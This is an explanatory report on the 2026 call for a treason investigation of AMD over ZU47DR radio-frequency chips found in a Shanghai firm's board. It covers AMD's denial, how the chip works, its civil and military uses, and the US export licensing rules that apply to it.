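# The call for a treason investigation of AMD over export-controlled radio chips in China

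## What did the analyst allege, and what did AMD answer?

In September 2026 Dylan Patel, the head of the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, called on the US government to investigate the American chip designer AMD (Advanced Micro Devices) for treason. His complaint concerned AMD's ZU47DR (full name XCZU47DR), a radio-frequency system-on-chip (RFSoC). An RFSoC turns incoming radio waves into numbers, processes them and generates new radio signals, all on a single chip. Mobile networks, satellite links, laboratory instruments and radars use such chips. Because they have both civil and military uses, US law treats the ZU47DR as a "dual-use" item, and exporting one to China normally requires a government licence.

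A Shanghai company was nevertheless offering a radio board built around a ZU47DR on an American crowdfunding site. Patel said that the chip was selling for about $1,000 in China, well below what American customers pay, and that AMD was selling it there. AMD replied that the case did not involve any direct sale or shipment by the company, and referred to diversion, the unlawful rerouting of goods by others.

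### The board from Shanghai

The company, Puzhi Electronic Technology, says it dates from 2017, has its headquarters in Shanghai's Pudong district, makes development boards for engineers and has exported to more than 60 countries. On 10 June 2026 it opened a campaign for the P047 on Crowd Supply, a site where electronics makers take orders before a production run. The P047 is a software-defined radio, which uses software and reprogrammable logic to do much of what older radios did with fixed circuits.

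The launch was public. *We Are Live!* (Yuan, 2026) gave the chip's full name and listed "advanced radar" and phased arrays (antennas that steer their beam electronically) among the uses, along with shortwave communication and spectrum monitoring. The next day, the trade site CNX Software covered it in *PZSDR P047 RF-ADC and RF-DAC high-end SDR board* (2026), with the chip's name in the headline. The fact behind the September row had therefore been public for more than three months, though readers needed to know that the chip required a licence for China to see its significance.

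Around 18 July, Puzhi's campaign page, *PZSDR P047 RF-ADC and RF-DAC*, still showed no backers and $0 raised towards a goal of $1, with five days left. Each board cost $6,699, so the goal doesn't indicate how many Puzhi meant to build. Puzhi said it produced and tested its boards in Shanghai and would then send them to Mouser Electronics, the distributor that ships Crowd Supply's orders to customers around the world. The chips therefore had to be in Shanghai before the finished boards could go anywhere else.

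Some were evidently there already. *Quick Start Guide* (Yuan, 2026), published on 20 July, takes buyers through unpacking the kit, setting the boot switches and reading the console output, which would be hard to write without a working board. *PZSDR*, an undated post on the hobbyist site RTL-SDR Blog, says Puzhi had tested groups of two and of seven synchronised boards. If that is right, Puzhi had at least seven ZU47DRs. The post gives the price as $8,749, but it is unclear whether that was before or after July's price of $6,699.

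It is unclear what happened to the campaign after its 23 July deadline. Tom's Hardware's *Leading semiconductor analyst says AMD should be investigated for 'treason'*, published on 24 September, still described Puzhi as crowdfunding the system and gave 6 November as the date Puzhi said it could ship. Either Puzhi had extended the deadline or the campaign had turned into ordinary advance orders. As of 6 December 2026, a month after that shipping date, no public account had turned up of the campaign's final total, of any change to the product after the accusation, or of a P047 reaching a customer.

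### What Patel wrote

In a post on X, made no later than 24 September, when Tom's Hardware quoted it, Patel accused AMD of "dumping U.S. military chips for 1/4 of the cost in China". He put the US list price at $36,000 and the price to American companies buying in volume at $4,000 to $5,000, against $1,000 quoted "in China to crowdfunding campaigns". (The "1/4" evidently compares the Chinese quote with the volume price; against the list price it would be one thirty-sixth.) He wrote that "AMD needs to be investigated for treason". He saw an export violation as only part of the problem, because AMD was "literally selling military end use components to an adversary" for less than it charged at home.

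That is a lot to pack into one post. It holds at least four claims, and they need quite different kinds of proof.

The easiest claim to accept is that ZU47DRs are available in China. Puzhi advertised a board containing one, published instructions for starting it up and said it made the boards in Shanghai. AMD did not dispute the claim. But the chips' availability does not establish who brought them there or whether that person had a licence.

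The claim that the chips are cheap in China has weaker support. As Tom's Hardware pointed out, the $1,000 is a price that Patel reported, and no seller had advertised it publicly. Still, there must be some reason a company can sell a complete radio for well under $10,000 when the chip alone lists for several times that. The *PZSDR* post had noted the same discrepancy and concluded that AMD was "obviously giving significantly better pricing to Asian manufacturers". Its writer was pleased that good radio hardware was getting cheaper and did not mention export law.

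The accusation depends on Patel's third claim, that AMD itself is the seller. The post as quoted contains no evidence for this except the price. It includes no invoice, no named AMD office or distributor, and no account of how the chips reached China. Patel inferred from the chip's low price in China that AMD "found a business opportunity" in selling it cheaply there. The price is compatible with that, but also with the chip changing hands several times after AMD sold it to somebody else, so the inference needs more evidence.

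The accusation of treason is a legal conclusion. The US Constitution defines the crime, and Patel's claims about the chips' presence, price and seller would not by themselves prove that anyone committed it, even if they were true. Under US law, the chip is a dual-use item, and the post's use of the word "military" does not change that.

### A few terms of export law

AMD's reply turns on some distinctions that need explaining first.

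An export control is a legal restriction on sending particular goods, software or know-how abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items. Weapons fall under separate rules. A licence is BIS's permission to send specific goods to a specific recipient for a specific use. Tom's Hardware expects that BIS would almost certainly refuse a licence to export the ZU47DR to China.

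The control still applies after a chip leaves the United States. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight to a newer set of BIS rules, uses the standard wording for what those rules restrict: "exports, reexports and transfers (in-country)". An export leaves the United States, a re-export goes from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer passes to a new owner or user within the same foreign country. A German firm that lawfully bought a ZU47DR would still be dealing with an American-controlled item if it later sold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai.

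Chip makers sell much of their output through distributors such as Avnet and DigiKey, which resell it to customers, many of whom the manufacturer never meets. Diversion occurs when goods leave their authorised path along such a chain and reach a buyer or country that the rules exclude. In one case, the US Department of Justice alleges that three defendants sought millions of dollars' worth of controlled computer chips from a California company for illegal shipment to China through Thailand. Prosecutors also use the word for finished equipment. The department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* concerns servers assembled in the United States. Both cases involve AI hardware, not the ZU47DR, but the alleged route through Thailand is the kind of diversion AMD had in mind.

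In a hypothetical case, AMD sells a hundred ZU47DRs to a distributor, which sells them to a maker of test equipment in Europe. The maker cancels a product and sells the leftover chips to a broker, who sells them to a buyer in Shanghai without a licence. The last sale breaks US law, but AMD's own sale may have been lawful, and AMD could truthfully say that it had shipped nothing to China. That would not settle whether AMD should have noticed a problem.

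### AMD's answer, clause by clause

AMD gave its statement to Tom's Hardware through a spokesperson. It runs to a few sentences, and they do different amounts of work.

AMD's response opens with a commitment to "full compliance with all U.S. and global export regulations" and a policy that requires the same of distributors, resellers and customers. This describes AMD's rules but doesn't show whether any of those firms broke them in this case.

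AMD then says, "Any shipment into restricted regions is a direct violation of our policy." Taken literally, this is too broad, since a shipment under a BIS licence would be lawful. AMD presumably means shipments without authorisation. It also refers to its "policy" rather than the law. AMD did not say that whoever supplied Puzhi had committed an offence, and perhaps could not have known that so early.

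AMD's denial is a single sentence: "This recent instance is unrelated to any direct AMD sales or shipments." This rules out a sale from AMD to Puzhi and contradicts the plainest form of Patel's claim, that AMD was itself dumping the chips on the Chinese market. But because it covers only "direct" sales or shipments, it does not rule out that AMD sold these same chips to a distributor or an equipment maker who passed them on. If anything, the rest of the statement suggests this, because it turns immediately to diversion. By calling the affair an "instance", AMD also seems to accept that something real had happened. It did not suggest that the chips were counterfeit or that Puzhi had none.

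Finally, AMD said that it investigates "all suspected diversion cases", and that if it finds a violation of law, it will report it to the authorities and stop doing business with the company concerned. Tom's Hardware noted that AMD had not explicitly confirmed opening an investigation into this case, although the statement could imply one. AMD's promise to report a violation also depends on AMD itself finding one.

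AMD's denial covered less than the accusation did. AMD did not address price, which was Patel's main evidence, or the word "treason". It also did not say whether it knew where Puzhi's chips had come from, whether it had tried to trace them, or whether Puzhi had ever been a customer of one of its distributors. These omissions are not evidence of guilt, and a company facing a possible legal inquiry has good reason to keep its first statement short.

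### The follow-up post and the Chinese coverage

According to Tom's Hardware, Patel wrote in a second post that AMD had told him the same thing it told the press. *分析师向AMD开炮* ("Analyst opens fire on AMD", 2026), published on 25 September by the technology news outlet Kuai Keji (快科技) on the Chinese portal Phoenix, reports that he also argued that a $36,000 chip offered for $1,000 on a Chinese crowdfunding platform was enough to show serious holes in export controls, whether or not AMD sold the chips directly.

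If Patel did write that, he had retreated considerably from his first post, which named a culprit and a crime. This version could be true even if AMD had done nothing wrong. But the paraphrase may be inaccurate. Crowd Supply is not a Chinese platform, and Puzhi offered a complete radio there for thousands of dollars, not a bare chip for $1,000. Either Patel's wording or the Chinese summary was imprecise, and Tom's Hardware does not report the argument.

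Otherwise, 快科技 followed the American report closely. It repeated the accusation, translated AMD's statement in full, and said that BIS almost never licenses such exports to China and that chips might have arrived through third countries. Tom's Hardware had contrasted the waits of 40 to 52 weeks that Western distributors were quoting for the ZU47DR with Puzhi's claim that it could ship on 6 November. 快科技 put this more sharply, writing that American buyers were queuing for the chip while a Chinese product was ready to deliver.

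The story reported that most people replying to Patel's post were unconvinced. A commentator using the name Irrational Analysis objected that the chip has many non-military uses and that most units go to the telecoms industry, and asked whether Patel had ever used one. Another user, Hand Banana, argued that a part can meet a military specification and still be the same silicon as the ordinary version, with the higher price paying for certification. A third put the going rate in China at about $800, down from a peak of $1,000 the previous year, which would make the chips a little cheaper than Patel had said. That user also argued that makers of AI chips sell directly to their customers, whereas chips like this one pass through many distributors and middlemen, so a price gap cannot simply be blamed on AMD. These are social media remarks by people whose knowledge of the trade is hard to check,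 but this last objection may be the most useful, because it addresses the weakest step in Patel's case, the inference from price to seller.

### Official reaction

General news coverage up to 6 December 2026 reported no response from BIS, the Justice Department or any member of Congress to Patel's demand. This is weak evidence that nobody in government took an interest, because the press could have missed a letter posted on a congressional committee's own site, and investigators seldom announce an export case before they bring charges.

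The US tightened its export controls on advanced computing chips that autumn, but not on the ZU47DR. The BIS rule that Holland & Knight describes took effect on 19 November and covers classes 3A090 and 4A090 on the US control list. The ZU47DR is in class 3A001.a.14.

In November, AMD's Chinese business also came under scrutiny over server firmware and licensing income. Hunterbrook Media, an outlet affiliated with a fund that had bet against AMD's shares, published a report on the company's links with blacklisted Chinese firms. AMD's shares fell 8% in one day after the report, according to Reuters' *AMD shares slide as report says China links could invite US scrutiny*. AMD said that the Hunterbrook report misrepresented its business and that it complies with US export law.

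## What can the chip do, and is it a military part?

Patel called ZU47DRs "military chips", and one of his critics answered that most such chips go to the telecoms industry. Both had a point, because mobile base stations and modern radars handle radio signals in much the same way, and the ZU47DR can do that job in either.

### From antenna to antenna

A radio wave hitting an antenna produces a tiny voltage that rises and falls millions or billions of times a second. In a traditional digital radio, a tuner mixes that voltage with a steady tone to shift the wanted signal to a lower frequency, and a filter removes the rest. A separate chip, an analog-to-digital converter (ADC), then turns the signal into numbers. The ZU47DR measures waves of up to 6 GHz directly, without a tuner.

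AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ RFSoC Data Sheet* (2023) lists eight analog-to-digital converters (ADCs) on the chip, each taking up to 5 billion samples a second (5 GSPS). Each sample is a 14-bit number, but noise and distortion make the last few bits unreliable. Xue (2026), in *An eight-channel RFSoC waveform digitizer with AC- and DC-coupled front ends*, tested a ZU47DR at Tsinghua University in Beijing with a tone of about 100 MHz. On the better of two input circuits, the chip performed like an ideal converter of a little over 9 bits.

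The samples then enter a digital down-converter, a fixed circuit that multiplies them by a tone generated on the chip. This shifts the wanted band down to around zero frequency, as a tuner would. The circuit filters out everything else and keeps as few as one in 40 samples. The user retunes the radio by changing the number that sets the tone's frequency.

The chip also contains a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), an area of logic whose circuits the user can rewire after manufacture. It has 930,300 logic cells and 4,272 signal-processing blocks, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Filtering a signal, or finding a known pulse in noise, consists largely of these operations, and the blocks all work at once. Xilinx (2021), which developed the chip and which AMD later bought, gives a peak of 6.6 trillion operations a second for related defence-grade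 chips with the same number of blocks. That figure assumes a symmetrical filter, which lets each block do the work of two.

The chip's six Arm processor cores handle the slower work. The research radio in *Accelerating Innovation in 6G Research* (2024) uses a closely related chip, the ZU48DR, whose processors run Linux, set up the clock circuits and load the user's design into the FPGA.

To transmit, the chip reverses the process. Digital up-converters shift the outgoing signal to its radio frequency, and eight 14-bit digital-to-analog converters (DACs) turn the numbers into voltages at up to 9.85 billion samples per second.

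Engineers can build the same thing from separate parts, but a set of Chinese slides on physics instruments, *基于RFSOC的多通道射频直接采样和重建系统的实现* ("Implementation of an RFSoC-based multichannel direct RF sampling and reconstruction system"), lists the drawbacks. Separate converters use a lot of power and need many fast serial links to the FPGA, so the designer has to buy a larger FPGA with more pins. The board also needs extra clock circuits and a small Linux computer. AMD's product brief, *Zynq UltraScale+ RFSoC*, says integration saves 50 to 75% in both power and space.

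Puzhi's campaign for the P047 includes a table comparing the board with cheaper models such as the HackRF One, which splits tuning and conversion between three chips. Both radios cover 1 MHz to 6 GHz, but the HackRF can take in only 20 MHz of that range at a time, with 8-bit samples, and its single channel must alternate between sending and receiving. The P047 has eight receivers and eight transmitters that can all run at once. The table gives the P047's bandwidth as 6 GHz, but that figure describes the range of frequencies the board can reach. At 5 GSPS, a single receiver can capture at most 2.5 GHz at a time.

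The P047 is also not a working radar by itself. Its maximum output is one milliwatt (0 dBm), about 1/200 of what an ordinary mobile phone can transmit. To detect aircraft with it, someone would have to add powerful amplifiers, sensitive receiver circuits and an antenna array, and write the radar software.

### How a 5 GSPS converter reaches 6 GHz

A converter must take more than two samples per cycle to record a wave without ambiguity, which sets a limit of 2.5 GHz at 5 billion samples per second (5 GSPS). The drone-borne imaging radar in *UAV-Borne Digital Radar System for Coherent Multistatic SAR Imaging* (2025) uses a ZU47DR and can generate and sample signals directly up to that frequency.

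The chip can still receive signals up to 6 GHz by using aliasing. If a wave's frequency is too high for the converter, the samples trace out a slower wave, much as a wagon wheel in a film can seem to turn slowly. The slower wave's frequency is the difference between the true frequency and the nearest multiple of the sampling rate. At 5 GSPS, a 4.25 GHz signal therefore appears at 5 − 4.25 = 0.75 GHz.

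A real signal at 0.75 GHz would appear at the same frequency in the samples as one at 4.25 GHz, and no later processing could reliably separate the two. The designer therefore puts an analogue filter in front of the converter to let in only the intended band. With the filter in place, the user knows that a signal appearing at 0.75 GHz came from 4.25 GHz.

Liu, Ruckman and Herbst tested how cleanly a ZU48DR samples radio signals directly at SLAC, a US national laboratory in California (*Evaluating Direct RF Sampling Performance for RFSoC-based Radio-frequency Astronomy Receivers*, 2023). They used the chip's DAC to produce tones at 4.25 and 5.25 GHz, filtered them and fed them back into an ADC running at 4.9152 GSPS, which made the tones appear at about 0.67 and 0.33 GHz. Within the 600 MHz band they examined, the strongest unwanted tone was about 80 decibels below the signal, or roughly 100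 million times weaker in power. They judged this good enough for most radio astronomy.

The 6 GHz limit exists because the chip's input circuits weaken higher-frequency signals too much. Frequencies below the limit include the L band (1–2 GHz) and S band (2–4 GHz), which many long-range surveillance radars use, along with the lower half of the C band and most mobile phone frequencies. Many fighter radars and missile seekers work at around 10 GHz or above. A designer could still use a ZU47DR in one of these, but would have to add the analogue mixer that the chip was meant to make unnecessary.

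### More data than the board can send out

With all eight receivers at full speed, the chip produces 560 Gbit/s of data (8 receivers × 5 billion samples per second × 14 bits). The P047 has two 100 Gbit/s optical ports, according to the *PZSDR* post, so it can send out just over a third of that data.

One answer is to record short bursts. Each time a pulse arrives, Xue's instrument keeps 4,096 samples per channel, about 0.8 microseconds of signal, and sends them over a single 100 Gbit/s link. It made 179,700 recordings a second for half an hour without losing any, but at 180,000 the link could not keep up. Even at 179,700, the instrument kept only about 15% of what its converters measured.

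Another option is to send all the data from fewer channels. The ZU48DR receiver in *Receiver Bandwidth Extension Beyond Nyquist Using Channel Bonding* (2022) streams data from one converter continuously at 5 GSPS over a link of the same speed, and can use other combinations of channels in bursts.

For most radios, it is better to discard unneeded data before it leaves the chip. Suppose a user wants a 100 MHz mobile channel from each of the eight antennas. The down-converters can keep one sample in 40, which leaves 125 million a second for each antenna. Each remaining sample is a pair of numbers, because the chip has to record the signal's phase as well as its strength. At 16 bits per number, the total is 8 × 125 million × 32 bits, or 32 Gbit/s, which one port can easily carry.

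The FPGA and its multipliers matter as much as the converters because a fast converter without them would need a separate chip to take in the full 560 Gbit/s.

### Steering a beam with arithmetic

A phased array steers its beam by timing the signals at its antennas. Suppose that these stand in a row, half a wavelength apart, and that a wave arrives from 30° to one side of straight ahead. It has to travel a little further to reach each successive antenna. The extra distance is the spacing times the sine of the angle, and sin 30° is one half, so the wave travels an extra quarter of a wavelength. A full wavelength is 360° of phase, which makes the step between neighbouring antennas 90°:

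phase step = 360° × (spacing ÷ wavelength) × sin(angle) = 360° × ½ × ½ = 90°

To listen in that direction, the FPGA shifts the second antenna's signal by 90°, the third's by 180° and so on, then adds the signals together. Signals from 30° reinforce each other, while those from most other directions partly cancel. With eight antennas, the ratio of the wanted signal's power to the receivers' own noise power is eight times what it would be with one. Applying the same shifts to the eight DACs points a transmitted beam. Changing the shifts moves the beam, and the FPGA can apply several sets of shifts at once to listen in several directions.

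All this depends on the channels being synchronised. At 3 GHz, a 90° phase shift corresponds to a delay of 83 picoseconds, less than half the time between samples. If one channel ran a single sample late, its phase would be wrong by 216° and it would partly cancel the others. The converters therefore share a clock and a reference pulse, and Xue's instrument checks that they are aligned before it starts recording. Puzhi has reportedly tested seven synchronised boards. If those boards do stay synchronised, they could together drive an array of 56 antennas.

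The calculation is the same whether the array is tracking a phone or an aircraft. *A Direct-Conversion Digital Beamforming Array Receiver with 800 MHz Channel Bandwidth* (2019) used an earlier 16-channel RFSoC to form beams at 28 GHz, a frequency used for 5G. The survey *Emerging Prototyping Activities in Joint Radar-Communications* (2022) mentions a prototype RFSoC that did the equivalent job in an S-band phased-array radar. It also traces phased arrays to military radar, which had to follow small objects at long range, and describes their later spread to cars and indoor sensors.

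### The commercial and defence grades

AMD makes some RFSoCs specifically for military customers, but the ZU47DR is not one of them. Part numbers begin with XC for the commercial line and XQ for the defence line. Puzhi's campaign page lists its chip as XCZU47DR-2FFVE1156I, a commercial part. The 2021 Xilinx data sheet lists five RFSoCs in the XQ line, and none is a ZU47DR. Tom's Hardware found that this was still true in 2026.

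The ZU48DR comes in both grades, which makes it possible to see what a defence customer gets for the XQ label.

| | XCZU47DR | XCZU48DR | XQZU48DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade | Commercial | Commercial | Defence |
| ADCs | 8 at 5 GSPS | 8 at 5 GSPS | 8 at 5 GSPS |
| DACs | 8 at 9.85 GSPS | 8 at 9.85 GSPS | 8 at 9.85 GSPS |
| Signal-processing blocks | 4,272 | 4,272 | 4,272 |
| Error-correction cores | 0 | 8 | 8 |
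| Ruggedised package | No | No | Yes |

The two versions of the ZU48DR have the same converters and processing power. The XQ version is tougher and better documented. AMD's *Defense-Grade XQ UltraScale Architecture Portfolio* lists an operating range of −55°C to +125°C, along with tests for vibration, thermal shock and salt air. The solder contains lead, because pure tin can grow fine metal whiskers that cause short circuits. AMD also freezes the chip's layout, so that customers don't have to recertify their systems, and offers anti-tamper technology.

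These features matter a great deal in a missile or an aircraft but less in a ground station or a laboratory. The *PZSDR* post says that even the P047 can run from −40°C to +85°C.

The ZU47DR differs from the commercial ZU48DR mainly because it lacks the error-correction cores that repair damaged bits in 4G, 5G and cable transmissions. A radar designer would lose almost nothing by choosing the ZU47DR, because a radar detects echoes of its own pulses and has little use for those cores.

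The comparison largely supports Hand Banana's point that a military-specification part can cost more just because of its certification. But certification can't explain the price gap Patel complained of, because the *PZSDR* post found the commercial chip, with the same full part number as Puzhi's, selling for more than $30,000 at a Western distributor.

### Who uses it

The label "military chips" is wrong about AMD's product lines but partly right about how people use the chips, as AMD's own marketing shows. The company's RFSoC brief lists 5G equipment, cable networks, test instruments, satellite communications and phased-array radar as target applications. A 2025 AMD brief aimed at military radio users calls the family "ideal for phased-array radar, communications, and signal intelligence systems". Signals intelligence means intercepting and analysing other people's transmissions.

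The distributor Avnet's page *AMD Xilinx* says that AMD supplies the aerospace and defence industry with commercial parts as well as defence and space ones. AMD's *COTS Boards* (2025), a catalogue of partners' off-the-shelf products for that industry, includes two BittWare radio cards that use the ZU47DR. DigiKey's *Zynq UltraScale+ RFSoC ZU29DR/ZU43DR/ZU47DR/ZU48DR/ZU49DR* advertises a range of small plug-in computers for mobile networks and for electronic warfare, which includes jamming an enemy's radar and radio. One of these computers uses the ZU47DR.

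The chip also has civil uses, which researchers have documented in more detail than the military ones. *Characterising the Performance of High-Speed Data Converters for RFSoC-based Radio Astronomy Receivers* (2020) found a first-generation RFSoC suitable for many telescope receivers. Liu and colleagues had in mind instruments that study the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Xue designed the Tsinghua instrument to record pulses from particle detectors.

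The telecoms defence may be weaker for the ZU47DR than for some other RFSoCs. Byrne's *AMD Expands 5G RFSoC Portfolio* describes a separate RFSoC family, launched in 2021, with fixed circuits for jobs that every 5G radio must do. These circuits take up less of the chip and use less power than the same functions in an FPGA. The ZU47DR doesn't have them, so it is a less obvious choice for a new, mass-produced base station than the chips in that family. Most RFSoCs may well go to telecoms companies, but that wouldn't show that most ZU47DRs do. AMD's product documents don't break down sales by use.

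### Military research in China

Chinese engineers have published openly on RFSoCs, sometimes with military uses in mind. The clearest example is *Design of Ultra Wideband Digital Receiver Based on RFSoC* (2024), published in the journal *Modern Radar* by 商, 李 and 张 of the Nanjing Research Institute of Electronics Technology. The institute, also known as the 14th institute of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, is one of China's main developers of military radar. The paper describes a receiver that samples radio signals directly and can handle 2 GHz of spectrum at once. The engineers report that its test results meet the needs of radar and electronic warfare, and they expect such receivers to be widely used in both. They do not name the chip model in the abstract.

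*Implementation of a Lightweight and Customized Signal processing system based on RFSoC*, by Li, Wang and colleagues, describes a compact radar processor built at the Beijing Institute of Technology. It identifies the chip as the XCZU28DR, a first-generation commercial RFSoC with slower, 12-bit ADCs. The work shows that a commercial-grade RFSoC is good enough for a serious radar. The institute is one of seven Chinese universities with especially close ties to the defence industry, but that doesn't make every project there a military one, and the abstract mentions no military customer.

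Other Chinese projects are clearly civilian or could have both civilian and military uses. *Design of stepped frequency ground penetrating radar transceiver system based on RFSOC* (Jiang, Xie and Luo, 2025) describes a radar that uses one of the chips to look underground. *面向频谱认知的 RFSoC 宽带接收平台* ("An RFSoC wideband receiving platform for spectrum cognition"), by 徐, 胡 and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' space science centre, describes a receiver for monitoring the radio spectrum that fits on a 15 by 10 centimetre board. Such a receiver could help a telecoms regulator find illegal transmitters or an army find enemy ones.

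These four papers are evidence that military radar developers in China want chips like the ZU47DR and know how to use them, but none of the papers links a ZU47DR to a Chinese weapon. The developers' interest and skill give the US government a reason to control the chip, regardless of the letters on its package.

AMD may not be their only source. *Design of filter optimization based on domestic RFSoC* (Tu, Han and Shi, 2026), from the Beijing Institute of Radio Measurement, describes a way to filter samples from a Chinese-made RFSoC using far less of the chip's hardware. The abstract doesn't compare the chip with AMD's, so it is hard to tell how much a Chinese radar maker would lose by switching. Xue and Puzhi were still building with the ZU47DR in 2026.

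## When does US law allow this chip to go to China?

US export law controls the ZU47DR according to how finely and how quickly it can digitise a signal, regardless of whether it belongs to AMD's commercial or defence line. The chip's speed is more than twelve times the limit, so anyone sending one to China needs a licence from BIS. The agency's written policy favours granting licences for civilian customers, but Puzhi might well not have got one.

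### The speed limit

BIS keeps a list of dual-use items, the Commerce Control List, and gives each entry an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The ZU47DR's ECCN is 3A001.a.14. The 3 stands for electronics, and the A for physical goods rather than software or know-how. Paragraph "a" has the heading "General purpose integrated circuits", which doesn't match Patel's description of "military chips".

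BIS published the full wording in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2018 Plenary Decisions Implementation* (2020). The entry covers chips that "perform or are programmable to perform" two jobs. They must convert analog signals to digital ones above a certain speed, and they must store or process the resulting data. The speed limit depends on the number of bits in each sample:

| Resolution of each sample | BIS controls the chip above |
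|---|---|
| 8 or 9 bits | 1.3 GSPS |
| 10 or 11 bits | 1.0 GSPS |
| 12 or 13 bits | 1.0 GSPS |
| 14 or 15 bits | 0.4 GSPS |
| 16 bits or more | 0.18 GSPS |

The ZU47DR takes 14-bit samples at up to 5 GSPS, which is 12.5 times the 0.4 GSPS limit. It also processes them, so it meets both conditions.

An exporter looking for a way out won't find one in the technical notes. In Xue's tests at Tsinghua, noise reduced the chip's useful resolution to a little over 9 bits, but BIS counts the bits that the converter puts out, not the ones that are free of noise. Even if it did count only useful bits, the limit would be 1.3 GSPS, and the chip would be nearly four times over. Nor would it help to promise to run the converters slowly, because the notes use the maximum rate of a single channel. (They don't add separate channels together, so the chip's eight converters count as 5 GSPS and not 40.)

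The words "or are programmable" address another possible excuse, that an FPGA does nothing until its buyer loads a design. BIS left those words out by mistake in September 2020 and added them that December. The omission would have made little difference to the ZU47DR, because its built-in down-converters can process samples without the FPGA.

The entry doesn't mention the chip's transmitters at all. A ZU47DR with its eight digital-to-analog converters removed would have the same classification.

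Tom's Hardware still reported in September 2026 that the chip was classified under 3A001.a.14. BIS would have had to raise the 14-bit limit more than twelvefold since 2020 for the ZU47DR to fall outside that entry.

### Where the rule came from

The entry comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of more than 40 states that agree on common lists of arms and dual-use goods. Each member then writes the lists into its own law. The group approved the entry in December 2016, and the United States adopted it on 15 August 2017 through BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2016 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2017).

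BIS said the new entry covered chips that did the same job as the circuit boards and equipment in another entry, 3A002.h. Without the new entry, a manufacturer could have put a controlled board's functions on a single chip and faced a different set of rules. BIS expected no more than 50 extra licence applications a year.

No ZU47DR could have reached China before the export control took effect, so Puzhi's supply cannot be older stock, which may remain legal when export rules tighten. Xilinx announced the ZU47DR's generation of chips in February 2019, about eighteen months after the control began.

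### Which shipments need a licence

Each entry on the control list gives one or more reasons for control. To find out whether a shipment needs a licence, an exporter looks up those reasons in BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 738—Commerce Country Chart*, a grid with a row for each country. An X in the relevant column means the exporter needs a licence or an exception.

The US controls everything in 3A001 for national security (column 2) and anti-terrorism (column 1) reasons. Tom's Hardware mentioned both in explaining why shipments to China need a licence, but only the national security control requires one for China. BIS's *Part 742*, which sets out licensing policy, applies the anti-terrorism controls to Iran, North Korea and Syria. Some items in 3A001, including certain radiation-hardened chips and capacitors, also fall under missile or nuclear controls, but those in the ZU47DR's paragraph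 do not.

The national security rule requires a licence for every destination outside Country Group A:1, a set of close US partners. The practical result is as follows:

| Movement of a ZU47DR | Does it need an individual licence? |
|---|---|
| United States to Germany | No |
| United States to Thailand | Normally not, because of an exception |
| United States to China | Yes |
| Germany or Thailand to China | Yes |
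| One company in Shanghai to another | Perhaps not for that sale alone |

The licence exception that covers Thailand is called GBS, short for "Shipments to Country Group B countries". Group B contains dozens of countries, but not China. GBS covers only items that BIS controls for national security. BIS made 3A001.a.14 eligible from the start so that exporters wouldn't have to apply for licences to ship to "less sensitive destinations".

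GBS saves paperwork, but it also means that BIS doesn't examine the buyer beforehand. When an exporter applies to send a national security item to a country of this kind, BIS's policy is to approve unless there is a significant risk of diversion to a more restricted country, such as China. Under GBS there is no application, so the exporter has to judge that risk.

If a seller knows that the chips will go on from Thailand to Shanghai, the destination is China and the GBS exception doesn't apply. If the seller honestly believes that the chips will stay in Thailand but the buyer later sends them to Shanghai, the buyer needs a licence for the re-export.

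Other exceptions don't allow the chip to go to China either. One for low-value shipments covers the ZU47DR up to $5,000, but it also applies only to Group B, which excludes China, so the chip would not have qualified even at the $1,000 price that Patel reported. Another, for civil end users, let some national security items go to countries such as China until BIS abolished it in 2020.

It is less clear whether sales inside China need a licence. Tom's Hardware wrote that transferring the chip also normally requires one. But the general national security rules in *Part 742* refer to exports and re-exports, while a separate paragraph on chipmaking equipment adds "transfers (in-country)". A Shanghai trader may therefore not have needed a licence to sell Puzhi a chip that was already in the city. This would not make the chip's arrival in China lawful, and a person who knowingly deals in unlawfully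 exported goods can commit a separate offence.

### The difference from AI chips

Most of the public argument about chips and China concerns another entry, 3A090, which covers AI accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models. The United States introduced controls on these chips in October 2022 and revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends on how much computation it can do, whereas 3A001.a.14 depends on how well it digitises signals. The AI controls also have a different purpose. In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the government argued that such chips would help China build AI models and so pursue its aim of surpassing the United States and its allies militarily. The AI rules have also changed much more often. According to AskTraders'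 *Here's Why This Firm is Short AMD Stock*, the rule of November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. All five are in Country Group B, so an exporter can normally still send a ZU47DR there without a licence.

### Would BIS approve a sale to China?

Tom's Hardware predicted that BIS would almost certainly refuse, but it gave no figures and cited no rule. The written policy is considerably more permissive than that prediction suggests.

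Under *Part 742*, as it stood on 17 January 2026, BIS first assesses the risk that a Chinese buyer will divert the item to a military user or purpose. If it decides that the item is for a civilian user and purpose, it applies "a general policy of approval". If the item would make a "material contribution" to developing, producing, maintaining or operating weapons systems, BIS applies "a presumption of denial", which an applicant can in principle overcome.

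BIS applies stricter rules to some other exports to China. The same part of the regulations sets a flat "policy of denial" for certain satellite items. For some quantum computing items and advanced chipmaking technology, BIS presumes denial even if the Chinese customer is a civilian one. When BIS added this second rule, it left the paragraph that governs the ZU47DR as it was in an earlier BIS text. The agency could have used the same language to presume denial for every Chinese buyer of radio chips, but it didn't.

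Some license applications would be fairly easy to decide. A university would have a good case on paper if it wanted the chip to record pulses from particle detectors, as Xue's instrument does. The Nanjing radar institute would have a very poor case because its engineers have written about using RFSoC receivers in electronic warfare.

Puzhi is in between, because it makes boards for other people to use. BIS considers whether the chip suits the stated purpose, how much it would matter to the importing country's weapons, how reliable the parties are and whether US officials can check what happens to the chip. Puzhi's campaign listed "advanced radar" among the board's uses. Since the company was taking orders from the public, it could not have named all the boards' eventual users when it needed the chips.

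BIS also considers whether the importing country's government has policies that divert civilian imports to military use. American officials have long accused China of having such policies. This factor can count against almost any Chinese applicant, even if its own business is harmless. It is probably the best argument for Tom's Hardware's prediction.

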